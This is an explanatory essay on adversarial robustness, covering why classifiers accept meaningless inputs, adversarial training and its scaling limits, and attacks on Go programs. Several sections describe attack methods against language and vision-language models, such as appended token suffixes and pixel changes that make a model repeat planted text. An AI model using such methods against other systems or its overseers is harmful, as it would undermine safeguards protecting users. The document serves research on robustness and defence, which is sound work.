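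Higher ordinary accuracy sometimes goes with lower accuracy under shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trains models on handwritten digits whose colour usually indicates the right answer, then tests them where colour is a poorer guide. The relationship reverses when some training labels are wrong and the models fit every label, including the wrong ones. The usual pattern returns if the labels are clean or training stops early. The same reversal occurs with satellite images. Misleading cues and labelling mistakes are both common in real data, so the reversal can matter outside the laboratory.

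*Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) starts with CINIC-10, a set of small photographs on which Miller and colleagues found an almost perfect straight-line relationship with ordinary accuracy. It selects pictures that models tend to get wrong as their ordinary accuracy improves. On the resulting set, accuracy falls by about 20 points for many standard models as ordinary accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The pictures are natural and correctly labelled, and they were chosen so that a version of CLIP with further training gets all of them right. A reliable average trend can therefore hide many inputs on which accuracy falls as models improve, at least until a much better model comes along.

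### Changes that happen and changes that somebody chooses

A shift can raise the overall error rate just by making difficult pictures more common, as in the earlier example of night photographs. A more capable classifier makes fewer mistakes on most kinds of picture. If the weather or a new camera changes the mix of pictures, there is no particular reason for the kinds it still makes mistakes on to become more common, so it will usually still do better than a less capable one. The evidence supports the conclusion that capability helps when inputs change for reasons unrelated to the classifier's errors, though it doesn't guarantee good results under any particular shift.

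Classifiers can fail much more often when somebody searches for their remaining errors. Zimmerli and colleagues report 24 tests for four CLIP models of the same design, which give a rough idea of how much difference even a small choice of tests can make. The best of the four failed 18.5% of the time on average but 69.8% of the time on its worst test, a heavy mask of circles. Another model, trained on two billion filtered images, failed less often on average than one trained on 400 million (24.0% against 27.1%) but more often on its worst test (87.7% against 83.0%), so it was less safe against somebody free to pick the test. Comparing average and worst failure rates exaggerates the effect of choosing, because the worst mask also hides the most and the study did not test whether people could see through it.

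Pictures chosen because one classifier gets them wrong can be easier for later classifiers. ImageNet-A's creators downloaded many photographs and kept those that ResNet-50, a standard network, got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 did little better than chance on these pictures, but that performance improved rapidly among more accurate models. Better networks did not share all of ResNet-50's mistakes, and nobody repeated the search against each new model.

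These tests also don't measure how a classifier scores a picture that belongs to none of the classes, which matters for the smiley-faces, because every picture in them belongs to one. In ImageNet-R, the right answer for a cartoon of a dog is "dog", so a classifier that does well there has learned to ignore the difference between an animal and a drawing of one. By the same standard, the right answer for a drawing of a smile is "smile", which is the answer Hibbard expected a capable machine to reject.

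## Why classifiers are confident about inputs that mean nothing

A search for images with high scores can find ones that show nothing, such as noise that networks confidently label "cat". Part of the reason is that a standard image classifier converts its raw scores for each class into probabilities that add up to 1. With ten classes and no "none of these" option, an image gets a 90% probability of being a cat once its cat score is about 4.4 points above each of the other nine, whether or not it resembles a cat. Training adjusts the scores of photographs, so it doesn't directly control the scores of other images.

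This explains how a classifier can be confident about noise, but not why a search finds such images so easily in very accurate networks, or whether more accurate networks would have fewer of them.

### The set of images that a network calls a cat

Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure the whole set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class:

{ x : p(cat | x) > 0.9 }.

They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has three colour values, so a photograph is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space.

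Nobody can list the set, so they sampled it. They repeated the search that produced the noise "cats", starting from new random noise each time and stopping as soon as the probability passed 90%. The largest samples contained a million images.

They measured the dimension of each sample in two ways. The participation ratio roughly counts the directions in which the sample varies. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the sample's variances along its principal directions, the ratio is

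(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

A sample that varies equally in ten directions and not at all in the others has a participation ratio of 10. The second measure compares each image's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which are almost equal when the dimension is high. It underestimates the dimension unless the sample is enormous. The table shows participation ratios.

| Network | Dimensions of the image space | Images the network accepts | Real photographs of one class |
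|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | About 3,060 | About 10 |
| Standard network, ImageNet | 150,528 | Over 130,000 | About 20 |
| CLIP, photographs of scenes | 150,528 | Over 135,000 | About 20 |

The neighbour measure also differed widely between the accepted images and real photographs. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 500 for the accepted images and about 20 for the photographs, and for CLIP it was at least 3,450 and about 45.

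CLIP compares images with captions instead of using fixed classes, so the researchers counted an image as accepted if its similarity to a caption was at least 0.6. A real photograph typically scores only about 0.3 against a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", and plain noise scores about 0.25. The search still found images that look like noise but reach 0.6. An optimiser that maximised this score would therefore select them over typical photographs, as the argument about selecting mistakes requires.

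They also searched for images to match the caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg". The set of matching images had about the same dimension as the sets for real captions, so CLIP can give a high score even when the caption is meaningless.

### What dimension shows about volume and distance

Salvatore and colleagues argue that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so networks accept exponentially many images that people would reject. In their view, the set of images a network labels "cat" fills so much of image space that every other image lies close to it, which is why a tiny change to a picture of a dog can make the network label it "cat".

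A set of images can have a high dimension without having a large volume. If a network's output varies continuously and one image scores above 90% for a class such as "cat", all images close enough to it do too. The set of images that score above 90% for that class therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions in the strict mathematical sense, but it may still be tiny. A cube with sides half as long as those of the image space has the same dimension and takes up about one part in 10^925 of the volume. No image can have a probability above 90% for two classes at once, so the sets for the ten classes take up at most a tenth of the space each, on average.

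The participation ratio also depends on how the search works. The search starts from random noise, which varies equally in every direction, and stops at its first success. If a very small change is enough, the final images will still vary in nearly every direction, however small the set is.

The researchers' own simplified model shows that dimension is not enough. It replaces the set with a filled ellipsoid of d dimensions in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then roughly

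(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. With large radii, chosen to match the estimated volume of the standard network's set, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50 as d rises to 3,072. For comparison, the average between two random images is 512. But if R is close to zero, the formula gives 512 whatever d is, so a set with many dimensions is close to everything only if it is also wide.

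The distances are better evidence. In the least robust networks, the search hardly had to move from its starting noise to reach an accepted image, and slightly less when it started from real photographs. These short distances matter more than volume for an optimiser that controls every pixel, because it can reach accepted images without searching far.

If the explanation is right, the sets of inputs that networks accept should have lower dimension in networks that resist attacks better. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%, none of which had been designed to reduce the dimension. The most robust had participation ratios of around 250, still about 25 times the figure for photographs. A network with a robust accuracy of 43% accepted unrecognisable noise in every class. The search produced images that a person might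 call a horse, a dog or a deer only in the most robust networks, and only for a few classes.

A correlation across 18 networks doesn't show that lower dimension causes robustness. Some of the correlation may come from the 90% threshold, because robust networks usually assign even real photographs a probability of only 60–70%. The search has to push them past their normal confidence, which probably takes it further from the starting noise. The comparison with people is also rough, because the figures of 10 to 20 come from photographs in the datasets, whereas people would also accept drawings of cats or photographs with visible speckle.

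### Fragile features that really predict the answer

A network might accept such images because they contain patterns that are useful for recognising photographs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. Let y be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. The feature is useful if

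average of y × f(x) > 0

over the training distribution. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. A feature that is useful but not robust is fragile.

Suppose that photographs of cats are, on average, one brightness step lighter than photographs of dogs at certain scattered pixels. People would never notice, but over enough pixels the difference could be a reliable clue. An attacker who can change each pixel by eight steps can easily reverse it. Ordinary training selects features for their accuracy, so a classifier may still learn to use this one.

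To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random new class for each CIFAR-10 training photograph, altered the photograph very slightly until a standard network gave it that class, and changed its label to match. To a person, the resulting images look mislabelled, with dogs marked "cat" and ships marked "frog". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

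In a harder version of the experiment, all the photographs of a class had the same wrong label, so a network that relied on visible shapes would do worse than chance on the ordinary test. The new network still scored 43.7%. On a simplified version of ImageNet, networks scored 87.9% in the easier version of the experiment and 64.4% in the harder one. The tiny changes that fooled the first network must therefore have carried real information about the new class.

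In the reverse experiment, they rebuilt the training images so that, as far as possible, only the features used by a robust network remained useful. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with considerable robustness, which suggests that much of the weakness comes from the data.

Fragile features don't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran built some that don't use these features, and that a new network learns nothing useful from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in a particular set of network weights.

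A search could presumably add a cat's fragile features to noise as easily as to a picture of a dog, which would explain why a classifier sometimes labels noise as a cat. CLIP's response to a gibberish caption is harder to explain this way, because no class of photographs goes with the caption and so no feature can be good at predicting it.

### Two spheres and errors that sampling misses

Another explanation does not depend on misleading patterns in the data. In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to separate two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, of radius 1 and 1.3. A point's distance from the centre is enough to classify it correctly.

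After training on 50 million points, one network made no mistakes on 10 million random points from each sphere. The researchers then used a gradient search to look for errors, returning each point to its sphere after every step so that its correct label could not change. On the inner sphere, the search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. When the researchers repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no errors.

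They also proved a limit that applies to any classifier of these spheres. If the classifier gets a share p of the inner sphere right, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a limit of about 0.10. One error in a million gives 0.21, and one in a billion gives 0.27. Making errors ten million times rarer pushes them less than three times as far away.

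The reason is that nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever way the poles point. Even if all the errors form one compact patch around a pole, the patch must stretch almost to the equator to cover 1% of the surface. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a similar result for several classes on a sphere, showing that almost every point is close to any set that isn't too small.

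A simpler network shows how wrong parts can add up to a right answer. It accepts a point as belonging to the inner sphere if

Σ αᵢ zᵢ² < 1,

where zᵢ are the point's coordinates along 500 axes and αᵢ are numbers that the network learns. The rule is perfect only if every αᵢ lies between about 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, most of them did not, yet the network made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere. A random point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so values that are too high and too low cancel out. A search can instead find a point that lies almost entirely along one bad axis, where nothing cancels.

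A classifier can also be accurate while ignoring much of its input. Gilmer and colleagues calculate that in 2,000 dimensions, a network could ignore 62% of the coordinates and still make only about one error in 10^14. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes an attack on such a network that moves a point from the inner sphere to the outer sphere by increasing the ignored coordinates, so the network still accepts it as an inner point. The smiley-face is a similar false positive, because it lacks something essential that the classifier doesn't measure.

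Photographs aren't spread evenly over a sphere, so the limit need not apply to them. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors covering 1% of handwritten digits but lying 6.59 away from the average digit. An ordinary network that misclassified 0.7% of digits had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Its errors were much closer than its accuracy required, so its robustness could improve without any gain in accuracy.

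### More features than dimensions

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, look for the cause in how networks store information. There is good evidence that a network represents many features as directions in an internal space. If it has more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, and researchers say that the features are in superposition. The network's reading for feature j is then

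aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i,

where aᵢ is how strongly feature i is present and vᵢ is its direction. Suppose ten features unrelated to cats each overlap with the "cat" direction by 0.1. If all ten are present at strength 1, they add a full point to the cat reading without any cat. Ordinary photographs contain few features at once, which keeps this interference small, but a search can produce combinations that no photograph contains.

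The theory was tested on an artificial task in which each input holds evidence for several classes and the correct class is the one with the most. A computer can work out the correct class after any change to the input, so there is no doubt about which attacks succeed. The theory predicts the best attack from the angles between the features. When the network had to fit 30 classes into 10 dimensions, attacks found by gradient search had a similarity of 0.96 to the prediction, where 1 means the same direction and random directions score about 0. In 1,000 attempts on a network with one dimension per class, the search found no adversarial examples.

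The effect was less clear in image classifiers. When CIFAR-10's ten classes were compressed into two dimensions, the correlation between interference and an attack's side effects on the other classes was 0.89. With ten dimensions it was only 0.16, though attacks still succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only cause.

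This kind of interference seems likely in CLIP, because CLIP represents every possible caption, including gibberish, as a direction in the same limited space. That might explain why the gibberish caption behaved like the others, but neither study tested this explanation.

### Smoothness and the number of parameters

A classifier whose output changes sharply over short distances is easy to fool with small changes. The usual measure is the Lipschitz constant L, the largest change in output per unit of change in input. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network with p parameters that closely fits n noisy examples in d dimensions must have

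L ≥ roughly √(nd / p).

Fitting a million examples takes about a million parameters. If the examples have 1,000 dimensions, a network of that size must have an L of at least about 32. Lowering that minimum to 1 takes about a billion parameters.

The proof relies on the fact that, for many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere. The probability that a given smooth function matches n partly random labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family of functions needs about e^(nd/L²) members before one of them is likely to fit, and a family with p parameters has only about e^p.

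The theorem assumes that the labels are partly random and that the network fits them closely enough to memorise some of that randomness. Developers can avoid the conclusion by stopping training early. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) covers a much wider range of data. It shows that extra parameters can help with moderate amounts of data, but that a smooth fit can become impossible for a network of any size when the amount of data grows faster than exponentially with the dimension. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes later work that extends the law to common measures of classification error, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers networks with several outputs.

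Bubeck and Sellke also estimated, in what they call a highly speculative calculation, that a robust ImageNet classifier might need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Networks trained for robustness at the time had 100 million to 1 billion. The estimate is a minimum, so a network of that size could still be far from smooth. Smoothness also protects only inputs close to correctly labelled images. A perfectly smooth classifier could still label half of all noise "cat", since the theorem does not concern inputs far from the data.

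### Whether the problem shrinks as classifiers improve

A highly accurate classifier can avoid false positives. With 50 million training points, the simpler sphere network learned a perfect boundary, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another way to build a classifier that is robust on nearly all points of both spheres. But a simple, exact rule separates the spheres, and nobody has found such a rule for recognising cats.

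Higher accuracy on photographs gives little reason to expect robustness, since a better learner may use more fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple dataset on which a classifier could be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ordinary training produces an accurate but fragile classifier, and only training against attacks produces the robust one.

The spheres experiments suggest that errors get farther from typical inputs as accuracy improves, though very slowly. Training can also introduce errors into a network that had none. Gilmer and colleagues started one network with a perfect boundary and trained it further. Its average loss on test data fell, but after 1,000 steps a search could find errors.

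Extra internal dimensions should reduce interference if the number of features doesn't grow as fast, but a more capable network probably also represents more features. Some common training methods may make interference worse. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the number of dimensions an image classifier effectively used fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between interference and the attacks' side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

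CLIP's noise images are evidence that broad recognition ability doesn't by itself remove the problem. In the comparison of 18 networks, the ones that accepted the narrowest range of images resisted attacks best.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an online essay, quotes a 2018 disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano about whether more resources would help. Yudkowsky expected learned boundaries to keep odd faults, which he called squiggles, and wrote that developers "cannot iron out the squiggles just by using more computing power". Christiano guessed that classifying every slightly altered image correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly. He guessed that with enough of both, training against attacks would probably work.

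Results on the spheres support Christiano's guess about size and data. In 2,000 dimensions, a network with half the capacity needed for a perfect boundary had an estimated error rate of at most one in a billion, so a test would have given almost no sign that the network was too small. In 500 dimensions, a network with enough capacity still got most of its axes wrong when trained on only a million examples.

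## Whether scale, adversarial training and more computation remove adversarial inputs

Yudkowsky's and Christiano's 2018 forecasts about squiggles could both be right, because they cover different inputs. Christiano's forecast covered natural images that an attacker alters slightly. It relied on adversarial training, in which developers attack a classifier and then train it on the inputs the attack finds, with correct labels. Yudkowsky's forecast, as *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes it, covered any squiggle "findable by powerful intelligence", with no limit on how much an input could change. He doubted that Ian Goodfellow, a leading researcher on adversarial examples, would have a competitive learning method without such squiggles by the time people tried to build general AI with machine learning.

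Yudkowsky also ruled out success with any bounded amount of extra computing power, while Christiano did not say how much would be enough. Most later experiments bear on Christiano's forecast about small changes, because researchers can automatically score a classifier's answers to inputs changed in this way.

### Training against an attacker

Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard mathematical form in 2017. The trainer looks for the network parameters θ that solve

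min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here x is a training image, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change, and L is the loss. The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer problem by finding parameters that keep the loss low even after that change. If ε is zero, the attacker can't change the image, and the formula describes ordinary training.

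Adversarial training alternates between attacking the network and training it. The program adds a small random change to each image, then follows the gradient to raise the loss, bringing any colour value that exceeds the limit back within it. After about ten steps, it trains the network on the altered images with their original labels, then repeats the process on the next images with the updated network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that each round takes nine times as much computation as ordinary training.

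Adversarial training can force an attack to alter an image so that a person might well agree with the network's new answer. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a network that Madry and colleagues trained this way on handwritten digits. Attacks that could make large enough changes still succeeded, but by deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, or the middle left of an 8 to make a 3. Madry and colleagues warned that other kinds of attack, including some that use no gradients, could still work against networks trained by their method.

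The inner search finds a bad change, but not necessarily the worst one. If it always found the worst, a low enough average loss would mean that hardly any permitted change could fool the network. Since it may miss the worst change, training can produce a network that withstands one particular attack and little else. RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, therefore tests the networks it lists with a standard set of four attacks, and lowers a network's score when a stronger attack succeeds more often. One network's score fell from 75.28% to 73.10% after such an attack, and another's from 71.28% to 64.20%. Four of the defences on the list have robust accuracy below 2%.

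The table shows the most robust network published each year for CIFAR-10, under the usual limit of 8/255.

| Year | Accuracy on unaltered photographs (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.1 | 44.0 |
| 2019 | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| 2020 | 91.1 | 65.9 |
| 2021 | 92.2 | 66.6 |
| 2022 | 91.6 | 65.8 |
| 2023 | 93.3 | 71.1 |
| 2024 | 93.7 | 73.7 |

An ordinary network has about 95% ordinary accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, so adversarial training greatly improves robust accuracy for a small loss of ordinary accuracy. But progress has slowed. The best robust accuracy rose by about 22 points between 2018 and 2020 and by about eight points over the next four years. The 2024 network still ranked first in April 2026.

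These pictures are also easy to classify, because they are tiny and have only ten possible labels. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the best network on RobustBench correctly classifies 75.22% of unaltered photographs but has a robust accuracy of only 42.66%. Christiano was right about the direction in which adversarial training would move the results. Yudkowsky's doubt has also held up so far, even for small changes to small photographs.

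### What more scale would buy

Bartoldson and colleagues, who built the leading CIFAR-10 network, wanted to know whether the problem remained only because nobody had used enough scale. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial photographs, made by image generators of varying quality. They then fitted formulas to the networks' loss under attack. If the artificial photographs were as good as real ones, their main formula would be

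L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and its training set grow, but E remains however large they become. The estimates of E are around 0.5, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

The formulas also showed that the previous record-holder was too large for the amount of data it had trained on. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third of its size scored about one percentage point higher. A longer training run with a bigger network and 300 million artificial images then set a record of 73.71%, about three points above the old one.

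Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close to 90% would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, up to a billion times as many as their best network needed. 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time would need about 3,000 years to perform them.

On this estimate, Christiano's "enough" is not achievable in practice. But the estimate extrapolates a curve across about nine powers of ten, using one family of networks and one training method, so the computation actually needed could be very different. Better methods would also reduce it, as choosing a smaller network did.

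To find out why the ceiling might be 90% and not 100%, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 altered photographs, out of 10,000, that the team's best network got wrong. The team counted a photograph as valid if at least two of the four gave the right label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 no longer clearly matched their labels. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else.

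The people were right about roughly 64% of the 2,629 photographs. If they had been right about every photograph outside this set, their overall score would have been 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. Some of the network's remaining errors are therefore faults in the test, where a photograph may still be labelled "horse" after the attack has made the horse look like another animal. Excluding the invalid photographs raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the people's estimated score to 96.46%.

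This gives Christiano's side only limited support, because about a fifth of the valid photographs still fool the best network, and people can usually recognise them. The human scores also come from just three researchers. The attack targeted the network, so those scores do not show how well people would withstand an attack on human vision. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* reports a similar finding from other researchers, that changes which fool a robust network tend to fool people too. It cites this as a clue that removing the squiggles may be feasible, which seems reasonable for small changes.

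### Larger language models

Text classifiers allow a similar test over a much wider range of sizes. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned language models with 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters into classifiers for six yes-or-no tasks, including deciding whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, and whether the first word of a prompt is longer than the second.

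Howe and colleagues' main attack adds ten tokens to the end of a text. It uses gradients to find replacement tokens that might push the classifier towards the wrong answer, tries some of them, keeps the best and repeats. They attacked only texts the classifier had got right, so that they would not count ordinary errors as successful attacks. For two of the tasks, the added tokens could not change the correct answer, and for the others they checked a sample by hand.

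Increasing model size alone did not reliably protect against attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On the word-length task, accuracy on unaltered text rose from about 88% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest, but the larger models seemed no more robust. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also finds that larger models are not consistently more robust.

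Adversarial training was much more dependable. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model on 200 more texts and added the altered texts to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and more rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more computation overall because each round required more. Larger models that started out more robust kept their lead but did not extend it.

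Howe and colleagues also compared what attack and defence cost. Let D be the computation that a defender spends on adversarial training, and A the computation that an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. On the spam task, A grew roughly as

A ∝ D^s, with s below 1 for every model size.

If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only twice as much. When both sides double their compute, the attacker gains. But larger models shifted the whole relationship in the defender's favour. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more compute than defending it.

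The 2% attack success rate would be good for a spam filter but is less reassuring when an optimiser is searching for a high score, because the optimiser may be able to start from many different texts and needs only one success. With a 2% chance each time, 200 independent attempts would include at least one success about 98% of the time.

Adversarial training also protected models less well against attacks unlike those they had trained on, and scale helped only when the difference was small. When Howe and colleagues put the hostile tokens near the end of the text instead of at the very end, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly with training or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the beginning, training did not reliably protect models of any size, though the researchers ran that test only once.

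### More computation for each answer

Developers can also have a model use more computation on each input by writing out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues published earlier that year. In one, the prompt told a model to ignore everything between two markers, where the attacker could write anything. Longer reasoning brought the success rates of several kinds of attack close to zero.

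The benefit was much smaller for images. Zaremba and colleagues showed an OpenAI reasoning model pictures that an attack had optimised to fool Google's chatbot Bard, not the OpenAI model. The pictures fooled the OpenAI model 46% of the time, and still fooled it 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning they reported.

McDonald and colleagues suggest that a model can follow a protective instruction only if it represents the altered input well enough. If an attack has corrupted the model's internal representation of an image, more reasoning about that representation may not help. They therefore predict that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data, as they do after adversarial training.

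The researchers tested this on three versions of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures. The versions with no adversarial training, some, and a lot had average scores of 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5 respectively on four tests under attack. In one experiment, the picture contained a rude sentence, and the attacker altered the pixels to make the model repeat it. They ran the attack with and without an instruction to disregard text in the picture. The table gives the attacker's loss after 300 steps. A higher loss means the attacker is further from success.

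| Adversarial training | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| Some | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| A lot | 12.4 | 21.1 |

Each figure averages only two runs, but the instruction clearly helped the most robust model and did not help the other two. In another experiment, the attacker tried to make the models call a football a cube. An almost invisible pattern fooled the version with no adversarial training. To fool the most robust version, the attack had to make the ball visibly look something like a cube. When the researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that the ball was round, the attack took many more steps and had to make the cube more convincing.

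Longer reasoning also barely helped a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters until the researchers retrained the part that processes images to withstand attacks. In one example, the altered picture showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The retrained model's reasoning mentioned the snout 28 times. The original model's reasoning mentioned it four times and concluded that the snout was missing, which led to a wrong answer.

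McDonald and colleagues found that less robust models could also benefit from extra computation if the attacker was limited to smaller changes. Their results suggest that reasoning adds to a model's existing robustness but is a poor substitute for it. A model that reasons better would have the same difficulty if its representation of the input were equally easy to corrupt.

### A proof that capacity can help

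In a much simpler setting, capacity provably helps. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, study in-context learning, in which a model works out a rule from a few examples in its prompt. An adversary may replace the usual distribution of rules with the worst one within a distance ρ. They show that the model's average error is then at most

usual error + C₁ × ρ × √(d/m) + C₂ × ρ² / √N + a small remainder.

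Here d is the number of dimensions of each input, N is the number of examples in the prompt, and m is the size of each attention head, the component that combines information from different parts of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues use m as a measure of capacity and conclude that the largest shift a model can tolerate grows at least in proportion to √m, so quadrupling m at least doubles the tolerable shift. In simulations with values of m from 4 to 1,024, the tolerable shift grew roughly as m^0.45.

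This rule has a limit, because the formula's ρ² term does not contain m. Suppose the prompt holds 100 examples and the designers will accept an increase in error of 1. With C₂ = ½, the value in the proof, that term alone reaches 1 when ρ is about 4.5. Beyond that distance, the formula no longer guarantees that the increase stays within 1, even for an infinitely large model. Tolerating larger shifts would also take more examples.

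The proof assumes a model with a single layer and a simplified form of attention, trained to perfection on linear rules drawn from normal distributions. Tests on 21 real language models, with up to 7 billion parameters, agree with it only in a general way. The adversary in the proof also changes which tasks the model is given, rather than searching for an input that a fixed classifier gets wrong. The result therefore makes it more plausible that larger models tolerate limited shifts better, but it has little bearing on Yudkowsky's forecast.

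### Changes of any size

Adversarial training can reuse the label of the original photograph x because the limit ε keeps x + δ close to x. Without a limit, x + δ can be any image, so the original label may not apply, and the trainer would need the intended label of every new image that the attack finds.

A reader's comment under *Ironing Out the Squiggles* raises a problem with adversarial training against a superintelligent optimiser. Designers would need to specify what the optimiser can do, which might be anything, and know the right label for each result. They could ask people to judge each strange situation, but that would be slow and expensive, and people might have exploitable blind spots too.

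Adversarial training that limits how much an image can be changed does not reliably protect a classifier against changes outside that limit. Gilmer and colleagues found this with altered backgrounds, and Salvatore and colleagues found it with noise. Robust accuracy measures performance on images close to real photographs, but an optimiser that controls every pixel is not restricted to such images.

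In 2018 Christiano proposed a broader answer that does not depend on a limit, which was to keep training a system on whatever strange inputs it actually produces. The inputs would keep changing and some mistakes would continue, but he expected the total harm from poor performance to stay bounded. This seems sensible when each mistake does little harm. If a photo app accepts a drawing of a smile, for example, its developers can label the drawing and retrain the app.

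He recognised that this fails if a single mistake is too bad to correct, and that developers can't find every possible mistake by attacking a system. For those cases, he hoped to train a system that leaves a wide margin around anything catastrophic. It would not have to reproduce the intended boundary exactly. For instance, a smile recogniser could reject many real smiles, as long as it never accepted a molecular smiley-face.

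Another participant in the discussion doubted that this would work for a system with an ambitious task, such as preventing nuclear war, because avoiding catastrophe would be part of every decision it made. The experiments on images and text do not settle the question, because they score a classifier by how often an attack changes a right answer to a wrong one. Rejecting a real smile therefore counts as much as accepting a fake one, and a wide safety margin would not improve a classifier's score.

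## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to control more of it than the other. The rules determine who has won, so a program's failure is easier to identify than a classifier's error about whether a painted face is smiling, which people can dispute. The best Go programs play far better than any person. If superhuman performance on ordinary inputs guaranteed sound judgement on inputs that an adversary selects, these programs should be extremely hard to beat.

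Researchers have mostly tested this on KataGo, a free program created by David Wu and the strongest that anyone can download. One main output of its neural network suggests moves, and the other, called the value head, estimates the chance of winning from a given position. The value head is a classifier in the broad sense, with a board position as its input and the eventual winner as the intended label. It learned by predicting the results of KataGo's games against itself.

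KataGo also searches before each move. It tries possible continuations, rates the resulting positions with the value head, and favours moves that lead to high ratings. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines per move.

### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. The adversary started with a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its losses. It planned its moves by using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights or gradients. They trained the adversary first against an early, weak version of KataGo, then against stronger versions and deeper search as it improved.

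Their first adversary won through something close to a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo was trained on, territory that still contains enemy stones earns no points. The adversary left a few stones in KataGo's territory, and when KataGo passed too early, the adversary also passed and won. It was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

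The researchers repeated the training against the repaired program, and the new adversary found a real weakness in KataGo's play. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. They estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary is not a better Go player, because human amateurs beat it. So the amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateurs. Two different measures of skill help make sense of this:

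- average-case skill: the average of P(program beats o), for opponents o drawn from ordinary play
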